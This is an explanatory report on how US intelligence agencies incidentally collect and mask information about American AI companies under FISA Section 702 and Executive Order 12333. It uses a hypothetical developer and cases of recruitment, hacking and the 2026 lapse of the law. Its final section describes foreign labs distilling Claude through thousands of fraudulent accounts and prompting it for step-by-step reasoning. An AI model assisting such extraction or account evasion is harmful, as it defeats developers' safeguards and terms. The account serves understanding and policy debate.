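# Incidental collection and unmasking of US technology company information in foreign intelligence

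## How US agencies collect foreign intelligence, and who counts as a US person

When US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, they can also acquire information about American companies they were not spying on. Officials call this incidental collection, which means lawfully acquiring information to, from or about an American individual or company (legally a "US person") because a foreign target communicated with or about that person. An agency that reports on such a message usually masks the company's name by replacing it with a phrase like "a named U.S. company". Unmasking means giving the name to an authorised reader who asks for it.

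Such traffic is likely to discuss AI developers, since foreign governments have reasons to learn what the developers' models can do, to hire their staff and to steal their work. The US government publishes very little about AI companies in particular, and its rules and statistics cover US persons of every kind.

In a hypothetical case, an agency intercepts three messages involving Company A, a US-incorporated AI developer. In message 1, two foreign officials discuss what Company A's unreleased model can do. In message 2, a recruiter for a foreign state institute writes to one of its engineers. In message 3, a foreign state hacking team shares stolen logins for Company A and forty other US firms. Each time, the agency's target is a foreigner, but the agency also learns something about Company A.

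### Signals intelligence and the agencies that handle it

Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications, such as emails and phone calls, and other electronic signals, such as radar emissions. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main US agency that collects it. The NSA chooses foreign targets, collects their communications and sends reports to the rest of the government. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is better known for running human sources, but its analysts also use intercepts. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) uses them in national security investigations inside the United States, including spying and hacking cases. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) combines the agencies' information on terrorism, so it would rarely have reason to look at any of the Company A messages.

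Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) authorizes much of this collection. Only the NSA and the FBI may acquire communications under it, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The CIA and the NCTC receive some of the raw material and handle it under their own court-approved rules. Each agency can search only its own holdings.

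The FBI may receive data only on targets relevant to one of its open, full national security investigations, which in 2025 came to about 3 percent of Section 702 targets. The hackers in message 3 could well be among them. The two officials in message 1 probably would not be, in which case other agencies would have the raw text of their conversation and the FBI would learn of it only from a report.

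### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

Before collecting on anyone, an agency has to match the target to a need in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a list of priorities shaped by the President's guidance. It also needs a legal authority. Which authority applies depends largely on where the agency collects and whose help it needs.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence collection outside FISA, most of it abroad. The NSA normally works under this order when, for example, it intercepts a foreign ministry's satellite link from an overseas station without compelling an American company to help. No court approves the collection, but the Attorney General approves the procedures for handling information about US persons. Executive Order 14086, issued in October 2022, added privacy safeguards for people of any nationality. ODNI publishes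 target counts for FISA but none for Executive Order 12333, so the public cannot tell how much of the agencies' information about American companies was collected under the order.

Section 702 covers foreigners abroad whose messages are held by an American provider, such as a foreign official with a US email account. FISA, as Congress passed it in 1978, generally requires an individual court order for surveillance inside the United States, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 so that agencies could collect from US providers without such an order for each foreign target.

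A court reviews the programme, but only as a whole. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign one or more certifications, each describing a category of foreign intelligence to collect. They submit these to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), along with rules for choosing targets, for keeping and sharing the information collected (the minimization procedures) and for searching it. The Chief Justice designates the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts. If the judges find that the certifications and rules meet the statute and the Fourth Amendment, they approve them for up to a year.

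The government can then serve a provider with a directive, which is a binding instruction to assist. Individual targets are chosen only at this stage. If the recruiter in message 2 uses an American webmail account, an analyst who wants his messages must record the facts showing that the user of that address is a foreigner outside the United States and that the account is likely to yield intelligence in a certified category. The agency then "tasks" the address, and the provider hands over the recruiter's messages, including the one to Company A's engineer. No judge has ruled on whether the recruiter can be targeted, but Justice Department lawyers later review the NSA's targeting decisions and report violations to the court.

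The FISC sometimes refuses to approve a certification. In February 2025 it turned down a new one on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test for US person information. Foreign intelligence information normally only has to *relate* to protecting against a listed threat, or to national defence, security or foreign affairs. If it concerns a US person, including a US company, it has to be *necessary* for those purposes. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them in April.

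The certification topics that ODNI has made public are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. None is specifically about AI or technology. The officials, the state recruiter and the state hackers in the Company A messages would fit best under foreign governments. A private foreign AI company with no visible tie to a state would be harder to fit under any of these topics.

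AI companies might also receive directives. In 2024 Congress expanded the definition of a provider to include other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. A firm that stores its users' conversations with a chatbot arguably fits that definition. ODNI does not publish who has received directives.

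ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 268,590 targets in 2023, 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, the last a rise of about 20 percent in a year. The number has grown every year except 2020 since ODNI began reporting it. It is not an exact count of people, because a target can be a group or an organisation, and an agency counts two email addresses as two targets until it links them to the same user. The figure also leaves out people whose messages the agencies collect only because they were in touch with a target, such as Company A's engineer.

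### Who counts as a US person

FISA defines "US person" in 50 U.S.C. 1801(i). The term covers US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders), corporations incorporated in the United States, and unincorporated associations if a substantial number of their members are citizens or permanent residents. The one exception is for corporations and associations that are certain kinds of foreign power, such as an entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges directing and controlling.

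Companies can count as US persons, though the public debate over surveillance is mostly about individuals. Representative Jim Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, lists them alongside citizens and permanent residents in a fact sheet on Section 702. A narrower definition elsewhere in FISA, written for some of the yearly statistics, covers only individuals. ODNI uses the broader definition throughout its report, so a published number of "US persons" can include companies without showing how many.

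A corporation's status depends on where it was incorporated. Company A is a US person even if foreign investors own most of its shares. The American subsidiary of a foreign technology group is also a US person, unless it falls under the exception for foreign powers.

Suppose Company A sets up a subsidiary under British law for its London office. The subsidiary is a separate foreign corporation, so it is not a US person, even though Company A owns all of it. An agency could in principle target it under Section 702 for a foreign intelligence reason, but could not do so to collect a particular US person's communications, which would be reverse targeting. Americans who work in the London office remain US persons. An office abroad with no separate legal identity would presumably count as part of Company A.

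The engineer in message 2 may be a foreign citizen on a work visa, as many AI researchers in the United States are. A work visa, unlike a green card, does not make someone a US person. While the engineer is in California, the agency cannot target them under Section 702, which covers only people it reasonably believes to be outside the country. On a visit home, the engineer could become a target if the agency expected foreign intelligence from the account and was not using it to reach a US person. A green card would give the engineer the same protection as colleagues who are US persons.

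Agencies can still target US persons in some circumstances. To target Company A itself, an agency could ask the FISC for an individual order under Title I of FISA, which covers electronic surveillance. It would have to show probable cause that the company was a foreign power or an agent of one. ODNI estimates that 49 of the 606 targets of FISA's probable-cause orders in 2025 were US persons, but it does not separate companies from individuals.

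### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, although collection under it continues. Congress had extended the law for two years in April 2024 and twice more, briefly, in the spring of 2026, but the House rejected another extension on 11 June. EPIC, a privacy group that wants tighter rules, blames Republican leaders for refusing votes on reforms, including a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) points to Democratic opposition after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies.

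The legal effect was to repeal all of FISA's Title VII, with a transition clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders, authorisations and directives already issued stay in effect until they expire, and Title VII continues to apply to them. The FISC keeps its oversight, and providers keep their protection from lawsuits for complying. Providers can still challenge a directive before the court, and the government can still ask the court to enforce one. Information about Company A collected under a surviving certification is therefore subject to the same rules as before.

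How long this lasts depends on a court order that the public has not seen. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said the FISC had approved the programme until March 2027. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that also favours a warrant requirement, dates the approval to 17 March 2026 in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), which by its calculation allows collection until 17 March 2027. It also cites a precedent from 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply with a directive during a gap between Section 702 and its predecessor, and the FISC ordered it to comply. A company that refused now would risk fines of $250,000 a day or more.

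News From The States reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, called it a "dangerous assumption" that the programme would run seamlessly after expiry. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that Congress could have avoided the risk altogether. The Brennan Center has the stronger legal case, because the transition clause is plainly worded and the court has already enforced a similar one.

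The repeal of Title VII also removed Section 704, which required a court order before an agency targeted a US person outside the country. Such orders last at most 90 days, so any in force on 12 June have presumably expired. That would leave Executive Order 12333, under which the Attorney General, rather than a judge, approves such targeting. The repeal therefore reduces protection for an American employee of Company A working in London but does not change it for the foreign recruiter.

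The secrecy of the court's March 2026 opinion is now in dispute. In June, Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a long-standing critic of the programme, urged colleagues to read his classified letter on the court's findings before they voted. The government had 180 days to review the opinion for release. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline had passed without publication. In late November, EPIC sued for the opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems". Until the opinion is public, outsiders cannot check how well the agencies have followed the rules under which the programme now continues.

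In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702. Congress was most likely to do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that it nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan by the Republican senator Mike Rounds to attach Section 702 to the bill before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, took office. Himes also wanted to act by then, and predicted "a very different 702" otherwise. Advocacy groups urged Congress to keep the extension out of the defence bill, according to *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (Common Dreams, 2026). The matter was still unresolved on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant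 dispute* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual Title I order for each target once the certifications expire. Probable-cause orders had 606 targets in 2025, compared with 349,823 under Section 702, so much of the collection from US providers would probably stop. Some of it might continue under presidential authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked for a draft executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

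## What incidental collection is and how it differs from targeting a company

A foreign target can reveal information about Company A by communicating with the company or about it. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, counts both as incidental collection.

### Communications "of" a company and communications "concerning" it

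The NSA's July 2024 *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* distinguish communications with a company from communications about it. A communication is "of" a US person if the US person is a party to it. It is "concerning" a US person if it discusses or mentions one, unless it reveals only publicly available information. That exception covers anything a member of the public could get by asking, by searching public sources or by casual observation. If two foreign officials only repeat the test scores in Company A's press release, their conversation is not "concerning" Company A.

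The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the President, says in its *Review of FISA Section 702 and Recommendations for Reauthorization* (2023) that a conversation between two foreigners about a US person affects that person's privacy less than one in which the US person takes part. This is plausible for individuals but less so for companies. Foreign officials discussing what they have learned about Company A's unreleased model could reveal more of its confidential business than most of the emails its staff send abroad.

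All three of the invented Company A messages would be incidental collection, but they fall under the two terms differently.

In Message 1, two officials discuss Company A's unreleased model. This makes it a communication concerning Company A, even though the company neither sent nor received it. What the officials know is not public.

Message 2 is harder to classify. If the engineer is a US citizen, the recruiter's email is a US person's communication. It is less clear whether the email is also Company A's communication, because a corporation can only write and read through its staff, and the NSA's definitions do not settle when an employee's email counts as the employer's. An email to the engineer's work account about a joint project looks like the company's correspondence. A job offer sent to a private account looks like the engineer's alone, and it concerns Company A only if the recruiter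 mentions something non-public about the company. If the engineer is a foreigner on a work visa, the email may have no US person as a party.

Message 3 concerns forty-one American companies. The hackers may have no particular interest in Company A, which could be one line in a long list of stolen logins. Company A still falls within the definition, which covers a US person whom the message only mentions.

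### Mistaken targets and "about" collection

Incidental collection involves no mistake, because the agency meant to collect the target's messages and had the authority to do so. In inadvertent collection, the agency is wrong about the target. Suppose the recruiter in message 2 turns out to hold a green card, or flies to a conference in San Francisco while the NSA is still collecting from his account. The NSA must then stop collecting "without delay", treat whatever it collected while he was in the United States or a US person as domestic communications, and promptly destroy it. The NSA's director can make exceptions, but only in writing, one communication at a time, and on limited grounds such as significant foreign intelligence or an imminent threat to life.

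Some of these mistakes follow from the NSA's starting assumptions. If it does not know where someone is, or knows they are abroad, it presumes they are not a US person unless it has reason to think otherwise. It makes a similar presumption about unincorporated groups headquartered abroad. An open-source AI project run from Berlin would therefore count as foreign until the NSA had reason to believe a substantial number of its members were Americans or green card holders.

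"About" collection is the collection of messages that contain a reference to a target, such as an email address, but that the target neither sent nor received. Suppose the engineer writes to a friend in Toronto, "Has this man contacted you too?", and pastes in the recruiter's address. If the NSA collected that email because it contained the address, that would be "about" collection. Message 1 is about Company A only in the everyday sense. The NSA collected it because one of the officials was a target, so it is ordinary incidental collection.

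"About" collection, which gathered messages that mentioned a target but were not to or from one, took place in what the NSA calls upstream collection. Upstream collection takes traffic from the networks that carry it rather than from the company that hosts an account. The government stopped "about" collection in 2017, and Congress has since prohibited it outright. According to PCLOB, it has not resumed. Under the NSA's procedures, any such message is an unauthorised acquisition and must be destroyed as soon as someone recognises it. Analysts therefore have to check that a message is to or from a target before they use it.

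An agency therefore cannot use Section 702 to scan international traffic for every email that mentions a target's address and so collect what Company A's staff tell outsiders about that person.

### Limits on purpose

An agency could follow all of these rules and still choose a foreign target because it wanted to read an American's messages. This is called reverse targeting. The U.S. Code bans it in *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*, the part that contains Section 702. An agency may not target someone abroad if "the purpose of such acquisition is to target a particular, known person" whom it reasonably believes to be in the United States.

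The statute bases the ban on where a person is, though people often describe it as a protection for US persons. It covers the engineer on a work visa for as long as the engineer is in California. It also covers Company A, because FISA's definition of a person includes corporations. It does not obviously apply when an agency wants to learn about American AI companies in general, because the agency then has no particular, known person in mind.

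The statute also refers to "the" purpose and has no rule for cases where an agency has two. Elsewhere in Section 702, Congress required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the collection. This difference suggests that an agency with a genuine interest in a foreign target does not break the ban just because it also hopes to learn something about an American one.

Section 2.3(b) of the Department of Defense's *Executive Order 12333* requires agencies' procedures to permit the collection of foreign intelligence, "including such information concerning corporations or other commercial organizations". An agency therefore need not discard an intercept just because it names a company. But the same paragraph assigns collection inside the United States to the FBI or, when significant foreign intelligence is sought, to other authorised agencies. It then forbids "such elements"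 to collect foreign intelligence "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons".

On a plain reading, the prohibition covers only collection inside the United States, the subject of the sentence it belongs to, so it does not apply when the NSA intercepts a foreign ministry's satellite link from overseas. "Such elements" most naturally means the agencies other than the FBI. The order does not define "domestic activities". A training run at Company A's data centre in Texas would surely qualify, but the company's negotiations with a foreign government might not.

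In one respect, though, section 2.3(b) is broader than the ban on reverse targeting. Targeting someone normally means seeking their communications. An agency that collected message 1 to learn about Company A's model would not obtain any of Company A's communications, so it could argue that it had not targeted the company, even indirectly. But section 2.3(b) covers "information concerning" a US person's domestic activities, no matter whose communications contain it.

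Neither limit stops an agency from using an American company's equipment to reach foreigners. EPIC's *Executive Order 12333* cites the NSA's interception of unencrypted data between Google and Yahoo data centres, which the agency justified under the order. If the NSA wanted foreign users' messages, the companies were carriers rather than targets, however much of their traffic it intercepted. The Department of Defense's rules for carrying out the order, in *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022), also deal separately with intentional and incidental collection of information about US persons.

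### A foreign investor in Company A

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund owns 8 percent of Company A, and the official who manages the stake is abroad and uses an American email account. He is a legitimate Section 702 target because he works for a foreign government and his messages are likely to show its plans for its technology investments. But his most useful messages turn out to be about Company A. The company's finance chief sends him confidential updates on when the next model will be ready, and he passes them on to his ministry with comments.

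If the agency targeted the official to learn about his government's plans, all of this is incidental collection. The finance chief's updates are communications of Company A, and the official's notes to his ministry are communications concerning it. No rule limits how many of a target's messages may involve one American company, or how valuable those messages may be.

Now suppose a White House adviser wants to know how far Company A has got, and the agency targets the official because he receives the updates. The agency targets the same person and collects the same messages, but this is reverse targeting because its purpose is to get the communications of a particular, known company in the United States.

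Most real cases would probably fall in between. The agency might target the official for good reasons in January and find by June that the only reports anyone reads are about Company A. It would still have a foreign intelligence reason to continue, since a government's access to an American developer's plans is information about that government, but its main practical interest would have shifted to the company. The statute's wording favours the agency here, as long as its foreign purpose is still genuine. A reviewer might ask whether the agency would keep collecting if the official stopped hearing from Company A.

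The official's notes to his ministry are a weaker case for reverse targeting, because Company A is not a party to them. If the NSA wanted the notes only for what they revealed about the company's training schedule, section 2.3(b) would be the better objection, since the agency would be collecting from a provider inside the United States. If it took the same notes from a ministry's satellite link abroad, neither the reverse-targeting ban nor section 2.3(b) would clearly apply. The agency would still need to show that it was seeking foreign intelligence, and information about a domestic company's progress does not count as foreign intelligence just because a foreigner wrote it down.

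### How reviewers look for reverse targeting

The Attorney General must adopt guidelines for complying with Section 702's limits, including the ban on reverse targeting. An analyst's purpose is hard to observe, so the Justice Department lawyers who review the NSA's targets mostly rely on the reasons the analyst wrote down. In the investor's case, they could check whether the reasons refer to his government's plans and whether those reasons would justify the collection if he had no connection with Company A.

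The NSA procedures set deadlines for cases where the lawyers think the basis for a target may be insufficient. The NSA has ten business days to start identifying everything it collected and restricting its use, and 90 calendar days to finish. The Justice Department and ODNI then decide whether the targeting was proper. If they have not decided within 60 days, the Justice Department must promptly explain the delay to the FISC. If they find the targeting was improper, the NSA has a further 30 days to destroy the material and revise or recall any reports based on it. Readers who had learned about Company A from such a report would be told not to use it.

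Published targeting error rates are very low. ODNI's *28th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) gives an NSA targeting incident rate of 0.10 percent for the six months to May 2022. This rate is the number of incidents divided by the average number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers under collection on a given day. The reviewers concluded that staff were "appropriately focused on directing their efforts at non-United States persons". PCLOB puts the NSA's targeting compliance at 99.82 percent or better from 2021 through 2024, and the FBI's at 99.96 percent or better.

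These figures are better evidence about inadvertent collection than about reverse targeting. The incidents they count include targeting errors, delays in ending collection, incomplete documentation and late reports. If an analyst wanted Company A's emails but recorded a sound and true reason for targeting the investor, the case would not necessarily fall into any of these categories.

Critics have mostly focused on what agencies do with messages after collecting them. The Brennan Center's *PCLOB Report Reveals New Abuses of FISA Section 702* (2023) accepts that targeting Americans is prohibited but argues that agencies avoid the prohibition through "backdoor" searches, in which they look for a particular American's messages in data they have already collected. On this view, an agency seldom needs to reverse target anyone, because it can target the investor for proper reasons and search for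 Company A later. A reviewer who examines only the original targeting decision will therefore find nothing wrong.

Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023) has a section headed "The Real Targets Are Often Americans," but the evidence in that section also concerns searches, including improper ones related to protests and civil unrest. It shows that agencies have misused the data, not that they chose foreign targets to reach Americans. FBI searches for US persons have also fallen steeply since 2023.

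According to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, more than 60 percent of the terms that the NSA used in searches for US persons referred to companies and other entities rather than individuals. Some of these were connected with critical infrastructure, so many of the searches may have been looking for victims of hacking. The figure does not show how many of the terms referred to technology companies or AI developers. There is no publicly known case of an agency reverse targeting an AI company, but the public would be unlikely to hear of one.

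The Brennan Center has asked PCLOB to investigate how agencies choose Section 702 targets, with the aim of narrowing the criteria. It also warns that reforms to Section 702 will have limited effect while the legislation does not cover surveillance under Executive Order 12333. The warning is fair in the investor's case, because the agency might be able to intercept the investor's messages overseas under the order instead.

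### Whether "incidental" is the right word

Critics also object to the term itself. In ordinary English, something incidental is minor or happens by chance. But an agency that targets a foreign official responsible for following American AI developers knows in advance that his messages will discuss them, and may be counting on it. With hundreds of thousands of targets, the programme will predictably collect information about Americans, even when nobody can predict which ones. McKinney (2026), in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes that the programme "routinely sweeps in" Americans' messages. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, goes further and argues that the law has allowed the government to "evade privacy protections and spy on Americans".

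The government's defenders argue that incidental collection is much less intrusive than targeting, not that it is accidental. The PCLOB staff call it "different in scope and kind" from surveillance aimed at a US person. An agency that targeted Company A under a Title I order could read the company's internal emails, while an agency that targets the investor gets only what the company tells him and what he tells others.

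Federal appeals courts for the Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits have so far sided with the government, holding that incidental collection under Section 702 needs no warrant and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. All three cases were terrorism prosecutions, so the judges weighed an individual's privacy against the threat of an attack. A court might weigh the interests differently if a company objected to the collection of its trade secrets.

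The Second Circuit's reasoning partly supports the critics' point about the word "incidental". It held that foreign terrorists' communications with people inside the United States are at least as important to monitor as their communications with each other. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board similarly values such messages because they can quickly show whether an American is a potential victim of a foreign threat or a participant in it. On this account, the American side of the conversation is one reason for the programme. "Incidental" accurately describes, in legal terms, whom the agency targeted, but it is a poor guide to how often agencies obtain information about Americans or how much they want it.

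The argument about scope is strongest when a company has few foreign contacts. A large AI developer may deal with foreign investors, customers, suppliers and regulators, and several of them could be valid targets for unrelated reasons. Collection on each would reveal only part of the company's business, but an agency could combine the parts without targeting the company.

How much of this happens is unknown. The Brennan Center has urged PCLOB to work with the agencies to estimate how many communications involving US persons they collect incidentally under Section 702. Such an estimate would miss messages like 1 and 3 if it counted only communications in which a US person took part.

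## How foreign targets reveal information about US AI companies

A foreign target can reveal something about Company A by discussing it, recruiting its staff or trying to get at its technology. AI companies and security firms have published detailed accounts of foreign attempts to steal logins and copy models, and prosecutors have described a case of recruitment in court papers. But there is almost no public record of what foreign officials say to each other about American labs. The US government is also not publicly known to have said that it learned of any such activity by intercepting a message.

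### Discussing a lab

In message 1, two officials discuss Company A's unreleased model. Executives of a rival foreign developer might have a similar conversation, as might staff at a state investment fund and the ministry that owns it. These conversations could cover the model's test results, its release date or the number of chips Company A used to train it.

How much an intercept would disclose depends on where the officials got their information. If they have a source inside Company A, they may know results it has shared with nobody outside, but if they have only read the technology press, the agency learns nothing new about the company. They may also be guessing, or exaggerating an American lead to win a bigger budget. An analyst with only one conversation could be surer of what the officials believed about the model than of what it could do.

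Some of what foreign targets repeat about US AI companies may have come from the US government. On 24 April 2026 the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn foreign governments that three Chinese developers were copying American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The cable included a request to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models", according to TechRadar. A foreign official who heard this warning would probably report it to his own ministry. If the NSA intercepted his report, it would be collecting an American claim about American companies, and an analyst who did not recognise the claim's origin might treat it as independent confirmation.

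The public evidence that foreign officials discuss US labs is indirect. In ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published on 18 March, the agencies judge that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 and is working to depend less on it for AI. A government with those aims has strong reason to follow the leading American labs closely. But the agencies do not report any conversations about these labs, and the sections on AI, cyber threats and China do not name any lab. Those sections also do not mention attempts to copy American models, although Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had publicly accused three Chinese developers of this about three weeks earlier.

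The agencies seldom explain in the assessment how they know what they know about a foreign government. They use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how sure they are, and they offer policymakers more information in a classified setting. The sources they do give tend to be public. For instance, the figures for a March attack on a US medical technology company (200,000 systems erased and 50 terabytes of data taken) come from the hackers' own claim. The lack of any reference to AI labs is therefore weak evidence about what the agencies have intercepted.

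### Recruiting a lab's staff

The recruiter's email to Company A's engineer in message 2 might disclose only a name, a job title and an offer. The engineer's reply could disclose much more, because job applicants describe their work to show their value. If the agency is also collecting the recruiter's messages to his superiors, it may learn which of the engineer's colleagues he has approached and who seemed interested. A series of offers to people who work on the same technique would suggest that the institute lacks it and believes Company A has it.

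The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom federal prosecutors charged in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to the indictment, the chief executive of a Chinese start-up emailed Ding in June 2022 and offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding had begun copying confidential files to a personal account the month before, and he later founded his own company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

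The chief executive's emails closely resemble message 2, and an agency targeting him could have collected them incidentally. Nothing in the indictment suggests that one did. Prosecutors wrote that Google noticed further uploads in December 2023 and then learned that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. On the public record, Google made the discovery, but this does not rule out an intercept, since prosecutors need not mention intelligence they do not plan to use as evidence.

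Foreign states also place people in American companies. In the threat assessment, ODNI describes North Korean IT workers who use false credentials to get jobs with "unwitting companies", and warns that North Korea increasingly relies on such insiders to get around strong cyber defences. If one of these workers joined Company A, his messages to his handlers could reveal which systems he could reach and what he had copied. Company A might learn from those messages that it had hired him under a false name. The agencies do not say whether any AI developer has hired such a worker, or how they know about the scheme.

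One conviction and one general warning are not enough to estimate how often foreign states recruit from AI labs. Most approaches are probably legal job offers, which neither the engineer nor the employer has much reason to report.

### Breaking into a lab

Hackers' messages can reveal different things at different stages of an attack. Before a break-in, they may contain the names and addresses of employees who look easy to fool. Message 3 comes a little later, when the hackers have working logins for Company A but may not have used them. After a successful break-in, the messages might include the company's internal documents. An agency that intercepted those files would hold Company A's own records, which it could not have targeted directly without a court order. This would be the most revealing kind of incidental collection about an AI lab. There is no public sign that it has happened.

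There is good evidence that foreign hackers have tried to break into US AI organizations. In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group emailed malware to fewer than ten people connected with a single "leading U.S.-based artificial intelligence organization". The security company Proofpoint discovered the campaign, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had emailed malware to its employees, and that its security systems had blocked the messages sent to work addresses.

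In the autumn of 2026, Proofpoint said that a group it considers aligned with China had tried to steal the logins of people who work on AI policy, by impersonating a member of Anthropic's staff and someone who used to work at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The hackers first contacted policy researchers under these identities, then tried to get into their cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). Although Anthropic was not the target, an intercept of the hackers planning the operation would still have mentioned the company. It might have shown which of its employees they were impersonating and which outsiders they expected to trust that person.

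These findings came from Proofpoint and OpenAI. The agencies' public statements are more general. In the threat assessment, they call China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks, but they don't say which private companies China has attacked or how they know.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

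If the executives were right, intelligence agencies would have had little reason to target the hacker, so incidental collection probably would not have revealed the breach either. If they were wrong, an intercept might have been the government's only way of learning about the breach at the time. No public evidence suggests that there was an intercept. The case shows how much the government can depend on a company's own judgment about whether an intrusion matters to national security.

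A company may also fail to notice an intrusion. According to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. The scale measures how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that determine what a model can do. Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on two unnamed people. But *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, as saying that level 3 was "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China.

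Anthropic acknowledged something similar in its August risk report, where it wrote that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. A lab that cannot keep such hackers out may not detect them either. The government could then learn of a breach from the hackers' intercepted messages before the lab did, and would have to decide whether and how to warn the lab. However, neither the Financial Times report nor Anthropic's admission is evidence that a state has stolen a model.

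### Copying a model through its own service

Foreign developers can also learn from an American model without breaking into a company's systems. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American labs object when competitors secretly distill their models, usually through false accounts, because the labs' terms of service forbid it. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China.

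Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's staff asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave them examples of how to reach answers as well as the answers themselves.

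Anthropic published larger figures in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports these figures for five of the seven Chinese labs Anthropic accused. The totals cover different periods, so the last column shows daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
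| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about eighty times the total Anthropic reported for it in February, though part of the increase may reflect better detection. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also describes the practice as spreading among Chinese developers and notes that it could make US limits on chip sales less effective.

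All of these numbers come from Anthropic's analysis of its own traffic. Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It therefore did not need the NSA to identify who was behind the accounts.

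Suppose the NSA is targeting a manager at a foreign developer and intercepts a message telling his team to switch their false accounts to Company A's new model because it writes better code. The message would show that he considered the model's coding ability worth copying and that his team was using false accounts to get past Company A's checks. Later messages might show how much the copied data had helped, which Company A could not see in its own logs. Anthropic said in October that, according to early results, new safeguards had reduced the amount of data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. The distillers' own messages would be a good way to test that claim.

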